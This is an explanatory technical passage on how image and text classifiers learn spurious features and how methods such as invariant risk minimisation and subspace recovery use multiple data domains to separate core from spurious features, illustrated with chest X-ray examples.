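# Generalisation under distribution shift when spurious features cannot be enumerated

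## What spurious features are and why they often cannot be listed

A spurious feature is a property of an input that predicts the correct label in a model's training data but whose relation to the label can change elsewhere. Most photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand, so a classifier can score well by using the ground alone but fail on a cow in a desert. Researchers study this problem under several names, including shortcut learning, dataset bias and out-of-distribution generalisation. Many remedies start with a list of spurious features. For example, someone identifies the background as spurious, labels or edits it in every photograph, and trains the model to disregard it. For data pooled from many sources, the list may need thousands of entries, including features that may have no name.

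### A classifier for a hospital it has never seen

A neural network trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from many hospitals may be installed in a hospital that supplied none of them. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested a small-scale version of this situation in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained a model on scans from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested it on new scans from those two sites and on scans from a patient-care network in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model scores a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was 0.931 at the two training sites and 0.815 in Indiana.

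Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans but only 1.2% of the NIH scans, and a separate network could identify which of these hospitals a scan came from with more than 99.9% accuracy. Ranking scans by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set. That rule cannot distinguish between scans from the same hospital, and the jointly trained network scored only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. Its score of 0.815 in Indiana is no worse than either. The network probably detected pneumonia about as well in Indiana as elsewhere, and the pooled figure had overstated its skill. The comparison is rough because the Indiana set had only 39 scans with pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

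Each hospital here is a *domain*, a source of data with its own distribution (many papers write "environment"). Cloudy patches in the lung are a *core feature* because their relation to the diagnosis holds in every domain of interest. The characteristic look of a Mount Sinai image is a spurious feature, and it becomes a *shortcut* once a trained model relies on it. Whether a feature is spurious depends on where people will use the model. If they used it only at the two training hospitals, the look of each hospital's images would be a legitimate clue to how common pneumonia is there.

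An *attribute label* records whether a named spurious feature is present in an example, for instance whether the scan came from a portable machine. A *group* is the set of examples that share a class and a combination of attribute values, such as "pneumonia, portable machine". Ordinary training, called *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), ignores both. It pools the domains and picks the model f with the smallest average loss, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), over the n training examples. The usual measure of robustness is *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy in any group, which *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines formally. If a shortcut gives the right answer on 95% of test scans, a model that uses only the shortcut has an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

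Shortcuts can fail because the frequencies of groups change, even if the groups themselves stay the same. Zech and colleagues created these conditions by drawing 10,000 patients from each training site, holding the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, and varying the rate at each site, from 5% at both to 9.9% at one and 0.1% at the other. When the rates were equal, the network performed consistently in Indiana. When they differed roughly tenfold, its score on the training sites rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana.

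An unseen domain is a harder change to handle. The new hospital may own a scanner whose images resemble nothing in the training set. Developers who know the groups can give rare ones more weight, which may weaken the model's reliance on hospital signatures in general, but no training example represents the new scanner. Ye and colleagues call work on uneven groups "group robustness" and work on unseen domains "domain generalisation". In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) set the goal for unseen domains as finding the classifier with the smallest error in the worst domain it could meet. They note that in practice there are often only three or four training domains, too few to represent all the others.

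### Too many groups

N yes-or-no attributes produce 2ᴺ combinations, the count that *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) uses in its model of image data. Twenty spurious attributes and two classes therefore give 2 × 2²⁰ = 2,097,152 groups. Zech and colleagues had 158,323 scans from all three sites. Even if every scan fell in a different group, more than 92% of the groups would have no scans on which to measure accuracy.

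Chest X-rays could plausibly have twenty spurious features. *RoentMod*, a paper on synthetic modification of these scans, lists markers that reveal the institution or ward, the patient's age, sex and size, and devices such as pacemakers, tubes and lines. Research usually deals with far fewer. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) considers one confounder at a time, although it acknowledges that several can act at once. All but one of the correction methods it compares need group labels.

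Handling twenty binary attributes one at a time would reduce the number of groups to 80 (20 attributes × 2 values × 2 classes). This is feasible, but it misses cues that predict the label only in combination, as well as attributes that nobody thought of. Ye and colleagues warn that a model may come to rely on other spurious correlations while a method suppresses the targeted ones. The important quantity is *coverage*, the share of the relevant spurious features that a method addresses, but nobody can compute it without knowing how many such features exist.

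### Cues too faint to name

Nagarajan and colleagues built a case in which each spurious feature alone only weakly predicts the label. They trained a network to separate the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9 in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They added a second channel of faint pixels to each image, and each pixel independently agreed with the label 55% of the time in one training domain and 60% in the other. The digit itself stayed in the first channel as a core feature. When they reversed the relation at test time, so that every added pixel disagreed with the label, accuracy fell to 0.

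An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If each pixel's vote is correct with probability 0.55, the expected number of correct votes is 431, with a standard deviation of √(784 × 0.55 × 0.45) ≈ 13.9. Half the votes is 392, about 2.8 standard deviations below the mean, so a majority vote is right about 99.8% of the time. At 60% agreement, it is wrong on fewer than one in a hundred million images. The reversal does so much damage because correct votes outnumber wrong ones by only about 78 in the 55% domain, while all 784 votes are wrong at test.

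A partial list of spurious features helps little here. Neutralising half of the pixels still leaves 392, and a vote over those is correct about 98% of the time. With only 100 pixels left, the vote would still be correct about 84% of the time.

Nagarajan and colleagues also prove a general version for the max-margin classifier, the linear rule that leaves the widest gap between its boundary and the nearest training examples. Suppose one core feature predicts the label perfectly and D weak features each agree with the label with probability above (1 + c)/2. Once D is large enough, the combined weight on the weak features is at least c√D/2 times the weight on the core feature, so quadrupling the number of weak features doubles this minimum.

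A simultaneous reversal of 784 independent pixels is contrived, and no hospital would produce it, but other cases are closer to practice. In the same paper, the researchers tinted photographs of cats and dogs, bluish for 99.9% of the training images and greenish for the rest, without regard to species, and then tested on greenish images only. Accuracy dropped by 20% or more, even though colour and label were uncorrelated and tabulating colour against species would have revealed no problem. The researchers attribute the drop to the difference between the two colour channels, which is itself a copy of the picture. This copy helps on nearly all the training images but changes sign when green dominates.

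Researchers at Dartmouth Health trained networks on knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer, something an X-ray cannot show. The networks reached AUCs of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer (Medical Independent, 2025), using cues that no radiologist would have listed. Tools that display which parts of an image influence a network's output offer limited help. In *Mask of Truth*, a study that covered up parts of medical images, performance tests gave no sign of shortcuts in glaucoma detection. The explanation method could also miss shortcuts, because a network can rely on the correct region and still use the wrong feature within it.

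### Balancing away every correlation

If nobody can tell good cues from bad ones, developers might try to remove them all by adding or dropping examples until no simple feature predicts the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that this leaves either too many cues or too little signal to learn from. For example, a training set of four phrases might label "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the word pairs, and it will then misread "not very good" because it contains "very good".

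The obvious next step is to balance pairs as well. Schwartz and Stanovsky test this idea on the XOR function, whose output is 1 exactly when its two binary inputs differ. Neither input alone carries information about the output, but together they determine it. Balancing the pairs means adding each one again with the opposite label, after which no model can learn the function. By the same reasoning, a text dataset contains nothing to learn if every combination of words, up to the length of its longest document, is balanced. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether a useful middle ground exists.

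Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that full balance is desirable, because when context is thin, readers need default assumptions, such as that people are usually happy to receive a gift. They argue that balancing sets off an arms race, citing datasets such as HellaSWAG, whose makers filtered out examples that a model solved easily. The first baseline scored 47% on HellaSWAG, and later models scored 93%. Schwartz and Stanovsky take this to mean that stronger models find subtler correlations, although the scores alone could also reflect better understanding of language. They grant that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalisation. Balancing against one known attribute is more useful, but someone has to identify the attribute first.

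### What a search of ImageNet turned up

Some spurious features are visible objects, which people can find with little effort. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) searched all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, for harmful spurious features, meaning those that are enough on their own to make a model predict a class when the class object is absent.

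For each class, they took the activity in the network's last internal layer, weighted it by its contribution to that class, and computed the main directions along which it varies across the class's training images. For each of the 128 strongest directions, they started from a plain grey image and altered it to maximise the activity along that direction. They kept the ten directions whose pictures the network assigned to the class with the most confidence. A person then viewed these ten pictures, each with five training images and heat maps, and marked the directions that consistently showed something other than the class object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. The first labeller marked 337 directions. After a second labeller checked them, 322 harmful features in 230 classes remained.

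One spurious feature was the bird feeder, which was visible in 15% of the training images of hummingbirds. Four networks labelled real photographs of feeders without hummingbirds as "hummingbird". Some of these photographs showed bees on the feeder, and "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

Thirteen hours is not long, but 322 features is a minimum, because the labellers saw only ten directions per class from one network and counted a feature only if it looked like a recognisable thing. An earlier search with looser criteria had flagged 630 features in 357 classes but missed the feeder. Finding a feature also does not end a network's reliance on it. When Neuhaus and colleagues cut the contribution of the listed directions in that network, its score on a test set for 100 of the features rose from 0.630 to 0.763, where 1 would mean no reliance on them.

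Automated search can find more spurious features, but not all of them. For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (2026) writes candidate cues as executable rules, runs each rule on every training example and tests it statistically against each label. It keeps a rule only if the rule passes this test and exceeds a minimum odds ratio, a measure of how strongly the cue and label are associated. A pixel that agrees with the label 55% of the time has an odds ratio of about 1.5, so any higher minimum would discard each of the 784 pixels in the MNIST example.

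### Why training takes the shortcut anyway

When core features are noisy, spurious features can add information about the label, so we would expect models to use them. Nagarajan and colleagues ask why models use spurious features even when a core feature predicts the label perfectly, and they identify two mechanisms.

One reason classifiers rely on spurious features is geometric. A max-margin classifier uses the smallest weights that put every training example on the correct side by a fixed margin, and in real image data those weights grow with the number of examples to fit. A classifier that uses only the animal's shape needs weights large enough to fit every cow and camel. The weights can be smaller if the classifier uses the background for most examples and shape for the few exceptions, such as cows on sand. Let r be the size of the shape weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided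 by the size needed for all the data. With the background coded as +1 or −1, its weight s satisfies roughly 1 − 2√r ≤ s ≤ 1/r − 1. At r = 0.04 the lower bound is 0.6, so flipping the background changes the output by at least 1.2, enough to misclassify an example that was at the margin of 1. At r = 1 the upper bound is zero, so the classifier no longer uses the background as a shortcut.

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) describes similar behaviour in very large models, which use the spurious feature for the majority groups and memorise the examples in the minority groups.

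In the statistical mechanism, all examples affect the weights about equally early in training, so the background gains weight in proportion to 2p − 1, where p is the share of examples in which it agrees with the label. Later steps correct this very slowly. In the simplest case that Nagarajan and colleagues solve exactly, with p = 0.9, the background's weight is 26% of the core feature's weight at time 100 and still 13% at time 10,000. They isolated the effect in neural networks by duplicating majority examples until these outnumbered the minority ten to one. This left the geometry unchanged, but the networks became more vulnerable to shifts in the spurious feature. In one control experiment with neither skew, the network was still not fully robust, so other causes remain.

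Whether a spurious feature does harm also depends on how easily the model learns it. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) tested this with images that stacked two pictures, with a coat or dress at the bottom as the core feature and a perfectly correlated spurious picture on top. When the top picture was an easy handwritten digit, blanking it out reduced accuracy to about 51%. When it was a harder photograph of an aeroplane or a car, accuracy stayed at about 99%. Validation accuracy was above 99% in both cases, so it did not reveal the difference. Which features are easy to learn depends on the model, so a list of harmful features for one network may be wrong for another.

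### What a developer may know besides the data

Pooled data alone cannot show which features are spurious, so every method needs further information or assumptions. Some methods use *edits*, which are synthetic changes to an input that should alter a spurious feature but not the correct label. Others use a *proxy*, an observed variable that carries partial information about an unobserved cause of the shift. Others use *group inference*, which means guessing which group each example belongs to from a model's behaviour, without attribute labels.

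| Side information | In the hospital example | What it makes possible | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute labels | A note on each scan: portable machine, pacemaker, side marker | Measuring and evening out accuracy across the named groups | Unnamed attributes remain available as shortcuts |
| Edits | Copies of scans without the marker or with altered contrast | Training the model to give both versions the same answer | Reaches only changes that someone can synthesise without altering the diagnosis |
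| A description of the core features | Lung outlines, or a radiologist's account of what pneumonia looks like | Steering the model toward what should matter, with no list of what should not | Spurious signal can lie inside the described region |
| Domain labels | The hospital that supplied each scan | Looking for relations that hold in every training hospital | A cue that behaves alike in all training hospitals passes for a core feature |
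| Proxies | Ward or referral notes that hint at how ill the patients are | Adjusting for a cause that nobody recorded | Depends on how much the proxy reveals about that cause |
| Unlabelled data from the new domain | Scans from the new hospital without diagnoses | Seeing how the inputs differ there | Does not show how features relate to diagnoses there |
| Nothing | Scans and diagnoses only | Group inference, or general constraints on training | A model's errors may come from hard cases and not from shortcuts |

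## Checking whether the data can separate core from spurious features

Some datasets lack the information needed to tell core features from spurious ones, and no training method can supply it. Before choosing a remedy, developers should find out whether their data include domain labels, how many domains the data cover and how much those domains differ.

### Two explanations of the same pooled data

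Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, proved that inputs and labels alone cannot identify the core features. Their example has two binary features and can be restated using X-rays. Suppose hospitals A and B supply equal numbers of scans, half of them with pneumonia. In the pooled data, a shadow on the lung matches the diagnosis (present with pneumonia, absent without it) in 75% of scans, and a marker in the corner matches in 85%. The two features are independent within each diagnosis, so both match in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of scans, only the shadow in 11.25%, only the marker in 21.25% and neither in 3.75%.

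Two different accounts of the hospitals produce exactly these figures:

| | Shadow matches diagnosis | Marker matches diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow is core: hospital A | 75% | 80% |
| Shadow is core: hospital B | 75% | 90% |
| Marker is core: hospital A | 80% | 85% |
| Marker is core: hospital B | 70% | 85% |
| Pooled data, either way | 75% | 85% |

A radiologist would dismiss the second account using medical knowledge that the pooled data do not contain. More scans would not help, because both accounts give the same pooled frequencies. A theorem by Lin and colleagues extends this result beyond binary features. For essentially any pooled distribution with spurious features, the features can be divided another way that produces the same distribution but counts some of the spurious ones as core.

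They tested the point on two sets of coloured digits built with the frequencies above. In the first set the digit's shape is core and its colour spurious, and in the second the roles are swapped. At test time the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. EIIL, a method that guesses the domains from the behaviour of an ordinarily trained model, scored 67.2% on the first set and 17.8% on the second. Its guess works when the first model relies mainly on the spurious feature, which was true only of the first set. Ordinary training had the opposite fortune, with 14.5% and 80.1%. A method that received the true domain labels scored 66.4% and 84.7%, close to the 72.1% and 85.0% of a model that saw only the core feature. (ZIN itself infers domains from extra variables such as time or location.)

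### What domain labels add

If each scan is labelled with its hospital, we can see the separate rows of the table. If the marker's match rate moves from 80% to 90% between hospitals while the shadow's stays at 75%, the marker is the unstable feature. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that the common practice of shuffling examples from different sources destroys this information. For instance, the makers of MNIST mixed digits from different writers so that the training and test sets would look alike.

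Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method that did well on both sets of digits, turns the comparison into a training objective. Let Φ be a function that turns an input into a representation, w a classifier that works on that representation, and Rᵉ the average loss in domain e. IRM solves

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w, subject to w ∈ argmin_v Rᵉ(v ∘ Φ) for every training domain e.

The first part requires accurate predictions. The constraint requires one classifier to be the best possible in every domain, so that retraining it on any single hospital would not improve it there. A representation containing only the marker fails this constraint. When the marker indicates pneumonia, the correct probability is 0.8 in hospital A and 0.9 in hospital B, and no single classifier can output both. A representation containing only the shadow satisfies the constraint because the correct probability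 is 0.75 in both hospitals. This works only if the loss rewards accurate probabilities. If the loss only counted wrong answers, following the marker would be optimal in both hospitals.

Arjovsky and colleagues also give a regression example. X₁ has variance σ², the target Y equals X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. σ² is 10 in the first domain and 20 in the second. Predicting Y from X₁ gives a coefficient of 1 in both domains, while predicting it from X₂ gives 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second. Ordinary training relies on X₂ because it is the more accurate predictor in these domains, whereas IRM uses X₁. The gap between 0.952 and 0.976 is small enough that a developer with few samples could easily miss it.

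The constraint makes the problem hard to optimise, so in practice developers use a penalised version called IRMv1. It multiplies the model's output by a dummy factor w, fixed at 1, and minimises Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖²]. The gradient is zero when rescaling the output would not reduce the loss in that domain, and λ sets the weight of the gradient penalty relative to the loss. The next section covers IRM's mixed record on realistic benchmarks.

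### How many domains the linear theory requires

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) derived how many training domains IRM needs to ignore spurious features in a simple model. The label y is +1 or −1. The core features are Gaussian with mean y·μ_c and the same variance in every domain. The spurious features are also Gaussian, but their mean y·μₑ and variance σₑ² depend on the domain e. The input is a linear mixture of these features, and each domain supplies unlimited samples. With E training domains and dₛ spurious dimensions, the optimal IRM solution ignores the spurious features if and only if E > dₛ, except in degenerate cases.

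Several unstable features can add up to a stable one. For a Gaussian feature with mean ±m and variance v, the best weight in a logistic classifier is 2m/v, so any combination with the same m/v in every training domain satisfies IRM's constraint. Suppose the spurious features are a marker and the image contrast, each with variance 1. Among pneumonia scans, the marker averages 2 and the contrast 0 in hospital A, and the reverse holds in hospital B. Their sum has mean 2 and variance 2 in both hospitals, so its best weight is 2 in both. Adding the sum to the core features lowers the training loss, so IRM selects a predictor that includes it. A third hospital, where the marker averages 1 and the contrast 0, removes the problem. Weights a and b on the two features must then satisfy 2a = 2b = a, which forces both to zero. Each domain adds one such equation, and with dₛ spurious features, dₛ + 1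 domains leave no nonzero solution.

Rosenfeld and colleagues show that, with too few training domains, a predictor using only spurious features can satisfy the constraint and beat the best core-only predictor in the domains where those features are informative enough.

Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, lower the count by using more of the data's structure. Their method, ISR, replaces IRM's optimisation with linear algebra. For a problem with k classes it works as follows:

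1. Average the inputs of each class in each domain.
2. For each class, find the directions along which these averages differ between domains. The core features of a class have the same average everywhere, so the differences come from spurious features.
3. Combine the directions from all classes.
4. Remove them from the inputs and train an ordinary linear classifier on what remains.

E domains yield E − 1 directions per class, so k classes cover all dₛ spurious dimensions when (E − 1)k ≥ dₛ. This requires at least ⌈dₛ/k⌉ + 1 domains. For 1,000 spurious dimensions and 10 classes, that is 101 domains, compared with 1,001 for IRM. The reduction depends on the classes shifting in different directions. If a new scanner changes the images of all ten classes in the same way, it adds only one direction instead of ten.

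A second version of ISR compares covariances and needs only two domains. It assumes that all spurious features share one variance within a domain and that this variance differs between the two domains. The method would miss a spurious feature that had the same variance in both.

Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, replace the shared-variance assumption with the assumption that each domain's spurious covariances contain independent random variation. Their algorithm splits the domains into small separate sets. Each round uses a new set and looks for the largest projection of the features whose within-class covariances match across that set. A spurious combination that happens to match in one set is unlikely to match in the next, so each round can discard about half of the remaining spurious dimensions. The number of domains needed therefore grows only with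 the logarithm of dₛ, the number of spurious dimensions. For 1,000 spurious dimensions this suggests about ten rounds, but the theorem does not give the constant needed to convert rounds into a number of domains. They also prove that ordinary training and IRM can still fail in this model with dₛ domains or fewer. In a simulation with 3 core and 32 spurious dimensions and between 3 and 15 domains, their algorithm had the highest test accuracy.

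| Method | Domains needed | With 1,000 spurious dimensions | What it assumes about the spurious features |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | dₛ + 1 | 1,001 | Means and variances vary without special coincidences (two classes) |
| ISR, class averages | ⌈dₛ/k⌉ + 1 | 101 with 10 classes | Each class shifts in its own directions |
| ISR, covariances | 2 | 2 | One shared variance, different in the two domains |
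| Iterative feature matching | Order of log dₛ | No exact figure | Covariances vary at random |

ISR's classification methods and iterative feature matching also require the core features of each class to have the same distribution everywhere. This assumption would fail if one hospital admitted patients at a later stage of pneumonia than the others, even though cloudy patches in the lung would still be good evidence of pneumonia there.

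### Features that change together

These counts assume that every spurious dimension can change on its own, but the 784 faint pixels in the MNIST example of Nagarajan and colleagues all change together. With labels and pixels coded as ±1, each pixel's average in the positive class is 0.10 in one training domain (55% agreement) and 0.20 in the other (60%). A weighted sum of pixels has the same average in both domains only if its weights add up to zero, and such a sum carries no information about the label. In the linear theory, two domains are therefore enough, to a close approximation, to expose all 784 pixels as spurious. The number of domains needed depends more on how many independent ways the features change than on how many features there are.

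Experiments in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) support this reading. They used six small linear problems, by default with five core dimensions, five spurious dimensions, three domains and 10,000 samples per domain. At test time, Aubin and colleagues shuffled the spurious features across examples, so only a predictor that ignored them could do well. In one classification problem, each domain draws its own averages for the spurious features. IRM's error there was 48% to 49%, hardly better than guessing, and came close to the optimum only with about six domains, one more than the number of spurious dimensions (dₛ + 1). When Aubin and colleagues kept three domains and added spurious dimensions, every method they tested got worse.

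In a regression problem from the same collection, adding spurious dimensions did not hurt IRM. The domains differ only in a noise level, which changes how all the spurious features relate to the target at once. With three domains, the instability of fifty such features is about as easy to detect as that of five.

### A few diverse domains or many similar ones

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, use a separation parameter, γ, to measure how much the domains differ. At each value of the core features, they average each spurious coordinate within each domain and find the largest difference between any two domains in any coordinate's average. γ is the root mean square of these largest differences over the values of the core features. When the spurious averages do not depend on the core features, the largest difference is the same at every value,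 and γ equals it.

Their statistical results assume linear relations and Gaussian data. Suppose the core features span k of the d dimensions and each of |E| domains supplies n samples. The minimax rate is the smallest worst-case error that any method could achieve with unlimited computing. For the squared distance between the estimated and the true core subspace, it is proportional to

k(d − k) / (n|E|).

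The numerator is the number of free parameters in a k-dimensional subspace, which is 64 when k = 4 and d = 20. The rate holds when γ stays above a fixed minimum and nearby wrong subspaces are measurably less stable than the right one, a condition that Zhou and colleagues assume but do not derive.

For the case in which domains differ only in how strongly each spurious feature follows the label, they also find a threshold for the number of samples per domain:

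n* ∝ k(d − k) / (|E|γ²).

No method reliably recovers the core subspace when n is well below n*. When n is well above n*, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/(n|E|γ²). Because γ is squared and the number of domains |E| is not, 20 domains with γ = 0.6 have the same threshold n* as 720 domains with γ = 0.1. If the spurious relations are identical in all domains, no amount of data can separate core from spurious features.

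A large γ can still be misleading, because the domains may differ greatly in one coordinate but hardly at all in other spurious directions. The threshold formula assumes that the domains differ in every spurious direction by an amount comparable to γ, which requires at least d − k + 1 domains, the same number as for linear IRM. Diversity reduces the number of samples needed from each domain, but it makes up for missing domains only where the spurious features change in few independent ways.

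Adding domains does not make up for having too few samples in each. In *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, Zheng (2026) derives an error bound for binary classifiers trained on several domains. The bound guarantees a given error only if the average number of samples per domain exceeds the sum of two terms. The first is inversely proportional to the number of domains. The second depends on the complexity of the classifier and does not shrink as domains are added. A dataset with fewer samples per domain may still work, because the bound is only an upper limit on the error.

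### When the answer exists but is hard to compute

Even with enough diverse data, finding the core feature may take too long. Zhou and colleagues construct cases in which trying all candidate directions would find it from a moderate number of samples, but any fast (polynomial-time) algorithm that found it would also solve a problem they assume to be hard. In their starting data, the label depends on a hidden combination of a few variables among many. They draw such data separately for each domain and add one spurious variable, equal to the label times a domain-specific factor, plus noise. The construction needs only two domains.

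The added variable is easy to detect because its covariance with the label changes between the domains. Finding the hidden combination is hard, and would be just as hard within one domain. The barrier is therefore more about finding core features than removing spurious ones, and it rests on an assumption that known results motivate but do not prove.

Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) need a weaker assumption in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*. They ask whether any set of variables has the same non-zero regression coefficients in two domains, given the exact covariances. This question is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm answers it in every case unless P = NP, which is widely doubted. It remains hard even when the data determine the core variables uniquely.

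Both barriers concern the worst case. Zhou and colleagues list structures that make the search easier, such as spurious features whose correlation with the label visibly changes between domains while that of the core features does not. Gu and colleagues relax the problem by adding a penalty to ordinary regression, which is larger for variables whose inclusion makes the fit vary more between domains. Raising the penalty moves the solution gradually from the most accurate pooled predictor towards the invariant one. An intermediate penalty can be sensible. If 95% of cows stand on grass in one domain and 70% in another, a model that ignores the background is safe in the worst case, but it loses accuracy wherever more than half of cows stand on grass.

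### Measuring diversity in a trained network

Nobody can compute γ for photographs or scans, because its definition requires knowing which features are spurious. Zhou and colleagues propose a substitute, the diversity score, that needs only domain labels. They train an ordinary model on the pooled data and record the activations of its second-to-last layer. They then compute each activation's correlation with the label in each domain and subtract the activation's lowest correlation from its highest. The diversity score is the median of these ranges.

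In the two-hospital example, a feature that matches the diagnosis with probability p has a correlation of 2p − 1. If the shadow is core, its correlation is 0.5 in both hospitals, so its range is 0. The marker's correlations are 0.6 and 0.8, so its range is 0.2.

On three image datasets, the score rose with IRM's worst-group accuracy. One dataset contains coloured digits. CelebA contains portraits labelled by hair colour, with sex as the spurious feature. Waterbirds contains images of water and land birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds.

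| Dataset | Diversity score, less and more diverse version | Worst-group accuracy of IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 0.12 and 0.45 | 61% and 84% |
| CelebA | 0.18 and 0.38 | 82% and 90% |
| Waterbirds | 0.22 and 0.42 | 74% and 86% |

Six points are weak evidence for a diagnostic, and for CelebA and Waterbirds the comparison mixes two effects. The researchers made these datasets "more diverse" by removing a bias that all the domains shared, which also weakened the shortcut. Ordinary training, which doesn't use the domain labels, improved too, from 68% to 84% on Waterbirds.

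In simulations with 4 core and 16 spurious features, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of core features correctly identified from 20% to 100%. Raising the number of samples from 200 to 2,000 increased that share from 70% to 100%. In simulations designed to be hard, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer samples than the best fast method. Exhaustive search is feasible at this size because there are only 4,845 ways to choose 4 features from 20, but there are more than 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 from 1,000. The simulations used four domains by default, fewer than the 17 that the threshold theorem would require. The methods could still succeed because each simulated feature was a separate coordinate that they could check individually.

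Chance inflates the score. With 100 examples in a domain, the correlation of an irrelevant feature has a standard error of about 0.1. Across ten such domains, the gap between the highest and lowest correlations averages about 0.31, close to the scores of the diverse datasets above. Shuffling the domain labels and recomputing the score shows how much of it is noise.

Second, even a core feature's correlation with the label changes when class proportions differ between domains. Suppose a sign is present in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of patients without it at every hospital. Its correlation with the diagnosis would be about 0.70 in the Mount Sinai scans, where the pneumonia rate is 34.2%, and about 0.25 in the NIH scans, where the rate is 1.2%. Resampling every domain to the same class proportions removes this effect.

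Third, the median stays low if fewer than half of the activations move, however far they move. A plot of all the ranges is more informative than the single score. The score should also come from the ordinary model, because successful invariant training lowers it. On the coloured digits, the score fell from 0.040 to 0.011 during IRM training while worst-group accuracy rose from 71% to 84%.

### From linear theory to deep networks

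Lin and colleagues' impossibility theorem concerns the data themselves, so it applies to deep networks of any size. The domain counts transfer less directly because they assume linear mixtures and unlimited samples, and because nobody knows how many independent spurious dimensions a collection of photographs has.

For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a more pessimistic result. They construct a predictor that uses only core features near the training domains and behaves like an ordinarily trained model everywhere else. This behaviour elsewhere barely changes IRM's penalty, because almost no training examples lie outside the regions near those domains. With 1,000 spurious dimensions and regions that reach 1.22 times the typical distance of an example from its domain's mean, fewer than one in ten trillion examples lies outside them. In a new domain beyond these regions, the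 predictor is wrong on nearly all examples if the spurious relations are reversed strongly enough. The proof shows that such a solution exists and scores well on IRM's penalised objective, but not that training would find it.

Linear methods can still act on the features that a deep network has learned. Wang and colleagues trained networks as usual, then replaced the last layer with ISR. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 62.9% to 76.1% with class averages and to 82.5% with covariances. On CelebA it rose from 46.4% to 55.4% and 79.7% respectively. They treated each value of the known spurious attribute as a domain, so all birds on water formed one domain. The gains therefore depended on someone naming the attribute, and they do not show that ISR would remove thousands of unnamed cues from data divided by hospital.

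### Checks before choosing a method

1. Recover the domain labels from file headers, web addresses, dates or device numbers, and keep them through every step of preprocessing. If they are gone, the choice narrows to methods that bring in other information or openly rely on an assumption about which features a model learns first.
2. Tabulate classes against domains. A class that occurs in only one domain offers no comparison, since its core features and the look of that domain always appear together. Set aside domains with too few examples of a class to estimate a correlation.
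3. Estimate in how many ways the domains differ. Average the network's features for each class in each domain and run a principal component analysis on the averages, as ISR does. Repeat this with a growing number of domains. If the number of substantial directions levels off, the existing domains may cover most of the variation. If each added domain brings a new direction, an unseen hospital will probably bring another. This is a rule of thumb taken from the linear theory, with no guarantee for deep networks.
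4. Compute the correlation ranges with equal class proportions and compare them with the ranges under shuffled domain labels. If the two look alike, collect data from sources that differ more, or turn to edits, proxies or a description of the core features. More scans from the same hospitals will help only if noise is hiding a real difference.
5. If the ranges clearly exceed the noise, compare the number of samples with the threshold n*. The formula lacks a usable constant, so it can only rank options, such as doubling the samples per domain against adding domains that raise the diversity score by half. By the formula, the first halves the shortfall and the second reduces it by a factor of at least 2.25.
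6. List what all the training domains have in common, such as a scanner manufacturer, a country or a referral rule. A cue tied to any of these looks stable in every check above, and only a domain without it can expose the cue.

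## Building a baseline from pooled domains and large pretrained models

The first model to build is one trained by ordinary empirical risk minimisation (ERM) on the pooled domains, usually starting from a large pretrained network. It needs no list of spurious features, and it sets the score that any more elaborate method has to beat. On standard benchmarks, few methods have beaten it by much. However, pooling can create shortcuts that no single domain contains, and the features of pretrained networks can strongly encode which hospital or scanner produced each image.

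### Why pooled training is hard to beat

In 2021 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz published DomainBed, a benchmark suite that compares ERM with other methods under the same conditions. It trains each method on several image domains, tests it on a held-out domain, and chooses hyperparameters by random search without access to the test domain. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) cites its main result, that no algorithm in the suite outperformed carefully tuned ERM by more than 1%. It also cites ERM++, a 2025 follow-up in which further tuning lifted ERM above all the recent methods on DomainBed.

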